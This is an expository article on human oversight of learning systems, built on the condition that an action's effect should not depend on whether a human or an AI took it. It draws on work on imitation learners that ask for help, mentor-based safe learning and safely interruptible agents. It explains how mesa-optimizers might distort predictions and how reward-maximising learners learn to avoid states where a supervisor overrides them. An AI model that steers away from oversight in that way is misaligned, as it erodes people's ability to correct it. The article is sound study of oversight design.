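# Human oversight of AI when an action's effect depends on who took it

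## What it means for an action's effect not to depend on who took it

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an automated system does, judge its decisions and can step in when something goes wrong. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) defines it in nearly the same way and says the person should have the training and authority to overrule the system. This broad definition also includes what Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call "control", which is preventing a failure before or while the system runs. They use "oversight" only for policy and review after the fact.

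In many oversight schemes, a human and an AI system share a stream of decisions, and each takes some of the actions. One way to share is deferral, in which the system hands a decision to a human. For example, a program that checks welfare applications might pass a file to a caseworker when income records contradict the declared income. Under monitoring, the system acts and a person watches the results, as an inspector does at the end of an automated production line. In an override, a supervisor replaces the AI's action with a different one. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could override its classification, although some local managers discouraged or forbade this.

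Real arrangements can fall between these. Waymo's robotaxis ask remote staff for help in tricky spots such as construction zones, and the staff send back guidance, as Axios reported in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo titled its own account of this arrangement *Advice, not control* (2026). Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, likewise says its specialists advise a truck on request and never operate it. This is close to deferral, but the machine still takes the action, and it is a little unclear whose action it was.

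Sharing decisions in this way is simplest to analyse, and safest to learn from, if an action has the same effect whoever takes it. This condition is called causal neutrality. It is a reasonable assumption for a chess move, but much less so when an action affects other people and they can find out who took it.

### Policies, environments and learners

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The environment is everything that responds to the actions, including people other than the overseer. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) illustrates both with an employee at a high-end travel agency who looks after three fussy clients. Each observation tells her which client, if any, needs a restaurant that night. Her action is a set of four yes-or-no answers that tell the team finding the restaurant whether it should have plenty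 of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and good photographs for Instagram. Her policy is the probability that she gives each set of answers in each situation. She works by intuition and could not write these probabilities down. The clients are part of the environment, and they quit if the recommendations stop suiting them.

In imitation learning, a program watches a human "demonstrator" act and learns to choose as she would. The program that Cohen and colleagues design picks some of the answers itself while it is learning and asks the employee for the rest. In reinforcement learning, the program needs no example to copy. After it acts, it receives a number called the reward (say, a point for every month a client stays), and it shifts its policy towards actions that bring more reward.

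Imitating an employee is useful to a program only if the copied action has the same effect when the program takes it. The same condition must hold for a reinforcement learner when it learns from rewards that followed someone else's actions.

### The condition in two notations

Causal neutrality means that changing who took an action, while keeping the action and everything before it the same, does not change the probability of anything that follows. Cohen and colleagues call this "fairness", a word that in work on algorithms more often refers to how a system treats different groups of people. They need the condition for their strongest theorems, which compare events under the imitator with events under the human, and they note that keeping the two alike is "impossible if the environment discriminates between them".

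Their formal version, Definition 11, numbers the steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ At each step $a_t$ is the action and $o_t$ the observation that comes back. A third entry, $q_t$, records who chose: 1 for the human, 0 for the program. The sequence of these marks is the query record. Write $h_{<t}$ for the whole history before step $t$, marks included. The environment $\mu(o_t \mid h_{<t}\, q_t\, a_t)$ then gives the probability of each possible observation, and the human's policy $\pi^d(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ gives the probability of each action she might choose if asked. The definition has two halves:

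- The environment is fair if changing any of the marks $q_0, \dots, q_t$, and nothing else, leaves the probabilities $\mu(\cdot \mid h_{<t}\, q_t\, a_t)$ as they were.
- The human is fair if changing any of the earlier marks $q_0, \dots, q_{t-1}$, and nothing else, leaves her probabilities $\pi^d(\cdot \mid h_{<t})$ as they were.

The ranges differ because the environment responds after the action at step $t$, when the current mark could already have reached it. The human chooses only when the program asks her, so only earlier marks can affect her choice. Both halves cover these earlier marks. Suppose a client accepts Monday's recommendation, learns on Thursday that a program had picked it, and quits. Her quitting violates the first half, just as it would if she had quit on the spot.

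The second half is easier to overlook. The employee can respond to the earlier choices themselves, so if a client's last three restaurants were vegetarian, she may well pick a steakhouse. She breaks the condition only if she would have chosen differently had she picked those three herself. For example, she might think the program is timid and send the client somewhere adventurous to make up for it. The program would then learn from her reactions to it, when it was supposed to learn what she does working alone.

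Cohen and colleagues also offer a rough gloss, that the environment and the human are fair if they have no access to the imitator's internals. But lack of access doesn't guarantee fairness, because a client can read "chosen by our automated assistant" at the foot of a message and respond differently. Nor does fairness require it. A client who could read every line of the program's log would still satisfy the definition if their response didn't depend on who chose the action.

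The second notation comes from statistics. A potential outcome $Y(a)$ is what would happen in a given case if someone set the action to $a$ from outside, which differs from merely observing that $a$ occurred. Usually nobody sees more than one potential outcome per case. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, explain that this framework assumes each individual has exactly one potential outcome under each condition, and therefore that an exposure has the same effect however the individual came by it. Their example is a trial of cycling thirty miles a week in which, unknown to the researchers, some participants ride on hills and others on the flat. A person who would lose weight only on the hills has two potential outcomes under the single label "cycling thirty miles a week", so there is no definite answer to what cycling does for that person.

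Who took the action can be a hidden version in just this sense. The general condition, which Gonçalves (2026), in *Latent variation in pathogen strain-specific effects under multiple-versions-of-treatment theory*, credits to VanderWeele and Hernán, is $Y^{a,k} = Y^{a,k'}$ for all individuals, all actions $a$ and all versions $k$ and $k'$ of that action. Statisticians know it as treatment-variation irrelevance, and *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) sums it up as identical potential outcomes under different comparable versions of a treatment. With "human" and "AI" as the versions it becomes

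$$Y(a, \text{human}) = Y(a, \text{AI}) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Research on AI advice already uses a similar assumption. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) study judges who decide on bail, some with an algorithm's recommendation and some without. They assume $Y(0,d) = Y(1,d) = Y(d)$, meaning that for a given decision $d$, the arrestee behaves the same whether or not the judge saw a recommendation. This is plausible because the arrestee does not know whether the judge saw one, but it fails if the judge mentions the algorithm and the arrestee behaves differently as a result. The equation has the same form as the assumption that an action's effect does not depend on who took it, although here the judge makes every decision and only the advice varies.

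Whether the condition holds depends on the outcome someone has in mind. Gonçalves points out that a pathogen's strain might not affect whether a patient runs a fever but still affect whether the patient goes to hospital. Similarly, a client may get the same table for two at eight o'clock whoever books it, but the client's loyalty to the agency depends on who made the booking.

The two notations are not quite equivalent. The equation above covers only the environment. The human half needs a second equation, $A(x, q) = A(x, q')$ for any two query records $q$ and $q'$, where $A(x, q)$ is the action the human would choose after events $x$ with record $q$. The equations must also hold in every individual case, whereas Definition 11 concerns probabilities. Suppose one client in ten would leave on learning that a program had chosen the restaurant, and a different one in ten on learning that a person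 had. The chance of losing a client picked at random is one in ten either way, so the first step satisfies Definition 11 even though the first equation fails for a fifth of the clients. The next step does not satisfy the definition, because the clients who stay after a program's choice no longer include those who object to programs, and the response therefore depends on the record.

### Who can tell, and from what

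Three parties may be able to tell who acted: the environment, mainly through the people in it; the human who shares the decisions; and the model itself. Neither half of Definition 11 covers the model. This omission does no harm in Cohen and colleagues' design, because their program is meant to use the query record and learns only from the steps marked 1. It is a problem when a scheme relies on a model treating someone else's words as its own. For example, a tester may write the opening of an answer in a language model's turn, as if the model had produced it, to see how the model continues. This text is called a prefill. If the model can detect that it did not write the prefill, it may continue differently than if it had written the same words itself.

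A leak is any route by which one of the three can tell who acted and respond to it. The most obvious traces are labels and metadata, such as a sender's name, the author field on a code change, or a notice under a picture. Many of these are deliberate. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes source and provenance labels as platforms' main response to synthetic media. Memory is another trace. The employee recalls which recommendations she made last week, and a model with access to the earlier conversation can compare a new passage with its own previous turns. A third is style, which includes the rhythm of sentences, the delay before a reply, and the way a car brakes. If an agency strips the labels from its messages, memory and style can still reveal who acted.

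### Three differences that look alike in the data

Style raises an awkward question, because a message in a different style is arguably a different message. Suppose the agency finds that it loses clients at different rates depending on whether the program or the employee made the recommendations. At least three things could be going on:

1. **A response to who acted.** The client receives the very recommendation the employee would have sent, word for word, and leaves because a program sent it.
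2. **A difference in the action.** The program writes curt messages. The client leaves over the curtness, and would have left if the employee had been as curt.
3. **A difference in the cases.** The program keeps the easy clients and passes the difficult ones to the employee, who loses more of them.

Only the first violates causal neutrality, but the other two can produce the same table of results. Suppose a program and a group of caseworkers divide a thousand welfare files, 800 easy and 200 hard, and either would get 2 percent of the easy files and 20 percent of the hard ones wrong. The program decides the easy files and makes 16 errors, while the caseworkers decide the hard ones and make 40. The caseworkers' error rate is ten times the program's because their files were harder, not because of who decided them.

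Medical statistics has long separated differences between patients from differences in how a treatment is delivered. One condition in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) is that the equipment, clinician and workflow behind a treatment should not change the outcome. A separate condition is that the choice of patients should carry no further information about how they would have fared under the standard treatment. In the paper's radiotherapy example, patients receive proton therapy only if a model predicts a benefit of more than 10 percent, so they differ from the others before treatment starts. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in surgery, treating a patient's genome as a covariate (a feature of the case) and the surgeon's skill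 as a version of the treatment.

The term "version", however, covers both a difference in the action and a response to who took it. A skilled surgeon performs a different operation from a clumsy one. But a patient who recovers faster out of faith in a famous surgeon is responding to the name, and would also recover faster after an identical operation by someone else using that name. In oversight, the two need different remedies. A developer can fix a program's curtness by training it to write better, but training on style won't help with a client who objects to programs as such.

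Whether a detail is part of an action or a sign of who took it depends on how finely the action is described. If the action is only the text of a reply, then answering after two seconds is a sign that a program wrote it. If the action also includes the timing, then the same text sent at a different speed is a different action. A finer description leaves less room for hidden versions of the action, but Schwartz and colleagues note that the results then apply to fewer situations. Who chooses an action can also change how it is carried out. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Mothers who choose to start may continue for a different length of time from mothers who are assigned to start, so their babies' weights at three months may differ.

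When a human and a machine take turns, the machine's earlier actions help create the cases the human inherits. A driver who takes the wheel mid-skid, for example, faces a hard case that did not exist a minute earlier. Decisions also determine which outcomes can be observed. A judge who sets cash bail never learns what the arrestee would have done if released without it, which Ben-Michael and colleagues discuss as the selective labels problem. Telling these differences apart requires particular study designs. Random assignment of cases, the most familiar design, removes only the difference in the cases.

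### Origin and attribution

"Who took the action" can mean the origin of an action or text, which is whoever actually produced it, or its attribution, which is whoever it appears or is said to come from. A study can vary the two independently, as *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) does by treating the actual source of a piece of advice and its label as separate factors. Many studies vary only the label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that such designs, in which a person usually made every item, can estimate the effect of the label but not the effect of the actual source.

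The query record in Definition 11 shows who actually took each action, but people can respond only to what they believe or perceive. If the travel agency signs every message with the employee's name, and the program's messages read like hers, clients who detest automated advice won't know when they are getting it. The environment then satisfies the definition even though the clients care who advises them. The bail study relies on the same kind of ignorance. Attribution can also go wrong in the other direction. If a faulty template marks one of the employee's own messages as automated, the agency may lose the client, even though the query record has a 1 for that step.

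## An imitation learner that asks a human for help

The travel agency illustrates a method that Cohen and colleagues designed for situations that never restart. Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the learner can practise on fresh copies of the same situation, as a driving program could if it got a new car after every crash. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, so the agency's program has to learn while its choices have real consequences. It acts alone only to the extent that it is sure the employee might have done the same, and otherwise asks her.

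### How the program decides when to ask

The programmers begin with a list of models of the employee. Each model $\pi$ gives the probability that she picks each action after each possible history. It also has a starting weight $w(\pi)$, and the weights add up to 1. In the agency example a model is a set of twelve numbers, four for each of the three clients, and each number is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ models. At every step the program does four things:

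1. It updates the weights. Each model's new weight is proportional to $w(\pi) \prod_{k<t:\,q_k=1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$, so a model gains if it gave high probability to what the employee chose. Steps on which the program chose do not count.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the leading ones. A model stays if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the programmers set.
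3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives. It takes the action on its own with exactly that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The program asks the employee with the probability left over, $\theta$.

Suppose four models have weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first two stay and the third narrowly misses the cutoff, because 0.09 is less than 0.1 × 0.99. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the third stays too. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore makes the program more cautious. Suppose instead that only two models remain and the only question is whether a restaurant needs vegetarian dishes. One model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.5. The program answers "yes" with probability 0.5, answers "no" with probability 0.3, and asks the human with probability 0.2.

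Cohen and colleagues ran the agency example with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading models assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to one set of answers for the second client. The program used the lowest of these, 0.11, although the model with the most weight gave 0.22. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the program asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients need a restaurant on only three steps in eight, so it asked for help with roughly 4 percent of the recommendations.

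The program uses the lowest probability because a weighted average could let it take an action that only one model considers possible. If a model with 5 percent of the weight gives an action a probability of 0.2 and every other model rules it out, the average is 0.01 and the lowest is 0. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, discusses "mesa-optimizers", meaning here models that pursue a goal of their own and might distort their predictions to serve it. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, a distorted model can make the program ask for help more often but can't make it do anything the employee never would.

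The difference matters more if developers then train the imitator for reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reinforcement learner that must stay close to an imitator of trusted humans. An imitator that averages cannot rule out simple actions in novel situations, even actions the humans would never take, and the reinforcement learner can exploit this. They propose replacing it with the imitator that asks for help. But computing the asking imitator exactly is intractable, and they could not test the proposal on real systems.

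### Guarantees that hold without neutrality

Three of the theorems hold even if the clients and the employee respond to who acted. They assume that the employee's true policy $\pi^d$ is on the list, with some starting weight $w$. The first limits the asking:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. An infinite sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the program asks less and less often, though it may never stop. The second theorem is that the true policy stays among the leading models forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The third is that, if it does, the program's probabilities converge to the employee's.

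None of this requires neutrality, because it concerns only how well the program predicts the employee. Each model takes the whole history as input, including the record of queries. If she compensates for the program's cautious choices, some model can describe that habit and the program can learn it, but it then converges to how she behaves alongside the program.

The list must also contain a model of someone with that habit. In the agency example it doesn't, because every model's predictions depend only on which client needs a restaurant. An employee who compensated for the program would therefore violate the assumption behind all three theorems. The programmers could add models whose predictions also depend on the query record, but a longer list leaves less starting weight for the true model. Once $\alpha$ is chosen to suit $w$, the bound grows roughly with the fourth power of $1/w$, so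 halving the weight makes the bound about sixteen times larger.

The bound is very loose. If all the models in the agency example start with equal weight, the right-hand side is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, while the program asked 487 times in a simulation. The theorem is informative about the long run, but an agency can't use it to work out how much of the employee's time to set aside.

### Where the proof uses neutrality

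Two stronger theorems compare whole histories of events. One concerns the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each history has one probability with the program and another with the employee working alone. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, taken over the histories the program produces. In a neutral setting, as long as the true policy stays among the leading models, the divergence grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so its average per step goes to zero.

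The other theorem shows that unlikely events stay unlikely. If an event has a very small probability $p$ when the employee does everything, the probability that it happens with the program while the true policy stays among the leading models is at most roughly $t^2 s / (\log \tfrac{1}{p})^3$, where $s$ is the right-hand side of the bound on asking. If $p$ is zero, so is the bound. When $p$ is positive, the bound is weak. In the agency example, it falls below 1 only when $p$ is smaller than about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$.

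Both proofs start from one inequality. At a given step, let $d_a$ be the probability that the employee would pick action $a$, and $i_a$ the probability that the program picks it unaided. If the true policy is among the leading models, then $i_a \le d_a$, because $i_a$ is the minimum over a set that includes $d_a$. The action can also come about because the program asks and the employee picks it, so its total probability is

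$$i_a + \theta d_a \le (1+\theta)\, d_a.$$

In the vegetarian example, suppose the first model is true, so the employee says "no" with probability 0.3. With the program in place, the probability of "no" is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, or 1.2 times the employee's probability. This factor approaches 1 as the program asks less often.

The next step is from actions to events. Write $\mu_0(o \mid a)$ for the probability of response $o$ when the program picked $a$, and $\mu_1(o \mid a)$ for its probability when the employee did. Divide the probability of seeing $a$ and then $o$ with the program by the same probability with the employee alone:

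$$\frac{i_a\,\mu_0(o \mid a) + \theta d_a\,\mu_1(o \mid a)}{d_a\,\mu_1(o \mid a)} \;\le\; \frac{\mu_0(o \mid a)}{\mu_1(o \mid a)} + \theta$$

If the environment is neutral, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are equal, so they cancel and the ratio is at most $1 + \theta$. Multiplying this bound over all the steps limits how much more likely the program can make any history. If the environment is not neutral, the fraction $\mu_0/\mu_1$ remains at every step, and better imitation does not reduce it.

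The part of the condition about the human concerns $d_a$, which is the employee's probability after a history in which the program made some of the choices (in the numerator) or after the same events when she made all of them (in the denominator). The two terms cancel only if the query record doesn't change her probability.

### A client who minds who sent the message

Suppose a client quits with probability 0.001 after each message from the employee, and with probability 0.01 after an identical message from the program. If the employee sends 100 messages herself, the probability of losing the client is

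$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If a perfect imitator sends 99 of them and the employee sends one, it is

$$1 - 0.999 \times 0.99^{99} \approx 63\%.$$

The imitator has made no mistakes, and every message reads exactly as the employee would have written it. If it was certain to ask about the first message and never asked again, the factors $1 + \theta$ multiply to 2, so in a neutral environment the probability of losing the client is at most twice 9.5 percent, or 19 percent. The actual probability is more than three times that limit.

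As the program learns, it asks for help less often and loses the client more often. When it still asks about half of the messages, it loses the client about 42 percent of the time. A falling rate of questions would normally show that an imitator is improving. The program also does not adjust when clients leave, because only the employee's choices change the models' weights.

The KL bound also fails. While the client remains, each machine message adds about 0.014 to the divergence, no matter how well the program has learned to write. If new clients keep replacing the lost ones, the total divergence grows in proportion to the number of messages.

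In Cohen and colleagues' simulation, clients quit when the restaurants they have been sent fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than their own. Their decisions depend only on the restaurants, not on who chose them, so the simulated environment is neutral by construction. No client quit in 20 runs, but that is no evidence about clients who care who chose the restaurants.

### Could a learner that uses the query record do better?

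Cohen and colleagues remark that "it's unclear what imitation accomplishes" when identical actions have different effects depending on who selected them. They separate the objective of imitation, which is to pick actions as the human would, from its purpose, which is for events to unfold as they would have if she had chosen the actions. In a neutral environment, imitating her closely enough achieves that purpose. With the client above, it does not, and the program may serve the purpose better by acting differently from the employee.

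For example, suppose the program could combine its 99 messages into 20 longer ones without otherwise annoying the client. It would then lose the client about 18 percent of the time instead of 63. An imitator would never try this, because the employee sends her messages one by one. So the remark seems right about imitation, but it doesn't rule out a program doing something useful in such an environment.

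To find the better policy, the program would have to learn that the quitting rate depends on who chose the message, and the query record contains the information it needs. After any given history, chance decides whether the program asks, so the same message could have come from the program or the employee, and a difference in what follows is not due to the employee getting harder cases. This inference fails if she knows something about the client that is missing from the history, such as a complaint made over the phone. In practice, the program would also have to pool similar histories, since no full history occurs twice, and such comparisons become rarer as it asks less.

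The program loses clients while it learns this way. Suppose it only has to decide whether each of its own messages has a 0.01 or a 0.001 chance of making a client quit, and the true chance is 0.01. It needs about 330 messages on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the right answer, and about three clients will have quit by then.

Such a learner also needs some measure of which outcomes are good, so it is no longer purely an imitator. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns from reward and asks a human mentor for help less and less. Cohen and Hutter argue informally, and prove for a toy case, that the agent could do much better than some mentors, which an imitator can't be expected to do. But learning from reward is not enough if the agent ignores who acted. After equal numbers of human and machine messages,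 an agent that pooled them would estimate the risk at 0.0055, only a little over half the true risk of its own messages.

### A mentor with a fixed policy

A second line of work replaces the weighted models with a test of familiarity, partly because the weights are so hard to compute. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent receives an input $x$ and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x, y)$ of action $y$ is the probability of getting through that round without irreparable harm. The agent never sees payoffs, since in life one sees only whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It relies instead on an assumption called local generalization:

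$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, and $L$ is a constant. In words, advice given for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. The agent asks for help unless the mentor has already recommended, in a sufficiently similar situation, the action the agent is about to take.

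Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the share of steps on which the agent asks and its total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor, go to zero as the time horizon grows.

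A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward when some choices are irreversible. The number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, that term alone is about 530,000, so the agent could be asking for help on about half of its steps.

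Both papers assume that the mentor's actions are a fixed function of the situation. She may be mistaken, but she can't grow wary of the agent or answer differently because it handled the last ten cases itself. Real experts may well change their behavior depending on how often a machine asks them for help and what it asks about.

The papers also assume that an action's effect depends only on the situation and the action. In the 2024 paper, the agent earns the same payoff whether it asks the mentor or takes the mentor's action without asking. Later inputs may depend on anything that happened before, so a client could start making harder requests after noticing that a program is acting. But the paper scores the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so this harm would not count against the agent. The 2025 paper compares separate runs by the agent and the mentor, but it draws the next state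 from the same distribution $P(s, a)$ in both, so the next state can't depend on who acted.

This second assumption matters a lot because the mentor in the 2025 paper only demonstrates what she would do, and the agent then acts. In the client example above, the program would send all 100 messages, including any that the employee dictated, and would lose the client 63 percent of the time. If she sent them all herself, she would lose the client 9.5 percent of the time. No single $P(s, a)$ can produce both figures. One possible fix is to tell the mentor who will send the message and ask what she would send in the program's place. She might then recommend fewer messages, but the guarantee would compare the program with her advice rather than with what she could achieve herself.

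### Several mentors, or none

Two recent papers weaken the assumptions about the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) allows several mentors, who may be people or trusted AI systems, and each mentor's policy can depend on the whole history. The agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1, but its designers make it treat a reward as low as $-L$ as possible, for some large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new and could lose a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls to −1 or below. It also starts stretches of mentor control at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step one million.

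Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor at almost all times. Their mentors can react to past events, unlike Plaut's. But the history records only actions, observations and rewards, not who acted, so neither a mentor nor the environment can respond to who acted. The agent could not represent a client whose chance of quitting, given the same message and history, depends on who sent the message.

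*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor, because one may be too costly or unavailable. In each round, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 and can be arbitrarily bad. The agent learns only from the results of its own actions, so it never has to assume that they would have the same results as a human's. In the client example above, it would observe the risk of machine messages directly.

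The drawback is that the agent must take risks to learn anything. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss, and that if every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss goes to zero. Their positive result also requires each input to be independent of the earlier ones, which excludes a client whose patience runs out after repeated messages, and it assumes that the existing policy does well on the most familiar inputs. If developers trained that policy by imitating a human, this assumption may again depend on the policy's actions having the same effect as the human's.

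## A reinforcement learner whose actions a supervisor overrides

In Cohen and colleagues' design, the program chooses when the human acts, whereas with an override the supervisor chooses. An override makes a reinforcement learner's reward depend on the supervisor as well as on its own choice, so the system can learn things that nobody intended.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the boxes outside matter more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, which earns it nothing. Work outside is now worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes. The designers chose the right rewards, and the rescues still taught the robot the wrong lesson. Throwing out the interrupted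 trips is no safe fix, since Orseau and Armstrong note that this is also likely to introduce a bias. (For one thing, the remaining trips would all be dry ones.)

### An interruption as a change of policy

Their own solution is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy and not as an event in the task. Write $\pi$ for the robot's own policy, $h$ for the history so far, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ for what the robot does when someone interrupts it, such as backing away from a cliff. The robot then picks action $a$ with probability

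$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

Here $I(h)$ is 1 if the history calls for an interruption (for example, because someone has pressed the stop button) and 0 if it doesn't, with values in between for doubtful cases. The factor $\theta_t$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. When it does, the data look as if the robot itself decided to stop. A suitable algorithm will correctly learn that stopping in the rain earns nothing, without counting this against the decision to go outside.

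Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it ends up choosing as well as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, lacks the property but gains it with a small change. They also prove that an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment has a weaker version of the property.

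The proofs allow $\theta_t$ to approach 1 but not to start there, because the robot must sometimes carry out an action to learn its effect. One schedule they allow is $\theta = 1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a state. The stop button would still fail 10 percent of the time after 100 visits and 1 percent after 10,000. Those failure rates are tolerable when the robot is out in the rain, but not when it is at the edge of a cliff.

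### The chosen policy and the executed policy

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this idea by extending the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which action $a$ in state $s$ brings a reward $R(s,a)$ and leads to a next state $s'$ with some probability. They add an action-selection function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action $a$ actually takes place in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. Without a supervisor the two are the same. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who first tests the policy in simulation. It can also represent things that aren't supervision, such as a worn-out motor.

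Rewards and next states depend only on the action carried out, so the environment half of causal neutrality holds by construction. The only difficulty is how the learner interprets the overrides.

This depends on the learner's objective. Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives, all of which lead to optimal behaviour when nobody modifies the actions. In the formulas, $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less, and $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

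1. Reward maximisation picks the policy with the highest total, $\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \mid \pi\right]$. Evolution strategies, which try many slightly different policies and move towards the best ones, work this way.
2. Bellman optimality, the basis of Q-learning, requires $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.
3. Virtual policy value replaces the maximum with the learner's own next choice: $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\, Q(s',a')$.
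4. Empirical policy value uses the next action that really happens, overrides included: $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim P_A(\pi, s')}\, Q(s',a')$.

Under the last three, the learner takes the action with the highest $Q$.

The action-selection function doesn't appear in the second equation. Overrides change how often the learner sees an action in a given state, but not what follows when that action is taken. The solution is therefore the best policy for a world without a supervisor. The same is true of the third objective, because at the solution the learner's own next choice is already the best one. A reward maximiser, by contrast, compares policies by the reward they receive with the supervisor present, so it adapts to the overrides in any way that increases its reward.

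The fourth objective accounts for future overrides but treats the current action as if it were certain to go through. A learner with this objective may avoid states in which it expects an override, but it has no reason to change its current action to keep that action from being overridden. The fourth pair of conditions sometimes has no solution.

Langlois and Everitt also prove that table-based versions of Q-learning and Sarsa converge to these solutions when they exist, provided that every action takes place in every state infinitely often. A supervisor who always blocks an action breaks that condition, however much the learner tries to explore.

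### A two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and $\gamma = 0.5$. In state 1, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action $b$ gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1. In state 2, $a$ gives 1 and $b$ gives 0. To get exact values, suppose that the supervisor forces $b$ in state 2 half the time and that both actions there lead back to state 1.

Without the supervisor, the best policy is always $a$, which is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$. Q-learning arrives at the same answer with the supervisor present:

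$$Q(2,a) = 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2, \qquad Q(2,b) = 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1,$$
$$Q(1,a) = 1 + 0.5 \times \max(2, 1) = 2, \qquad Q(1,b) = 0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9.$$

The results of the overrides all go into $Q(2,b)$, which the maximum then discards. So the learner keeps choosing $a$ and expects 2, but it gets about 1.67, the solution of $V = 1 + 0.5\,(0.5 + 0.5V)$.

A learner that always chose $b$ in state 1 would never meet the supervisor and would earn $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$. A learner that maximises reward therefore chooses $b$. A learner that uses empirical policy value also chooses $b$, because its $Q(1,a)$ is $1 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 1.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9) = 1.7$, which is less than 1.8.

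All this assumes that the log contains the action that took place. If it contains the learner's choice instead, an override in state 2 appears as an $a$ that earned nothing. Then $Q(2,a)$ falls to $0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.8 = 1.4$, $Q(1,a)$ falls to 1.7, and Q-learning also picks $b$, even though the algorithm and the events are the same as before.

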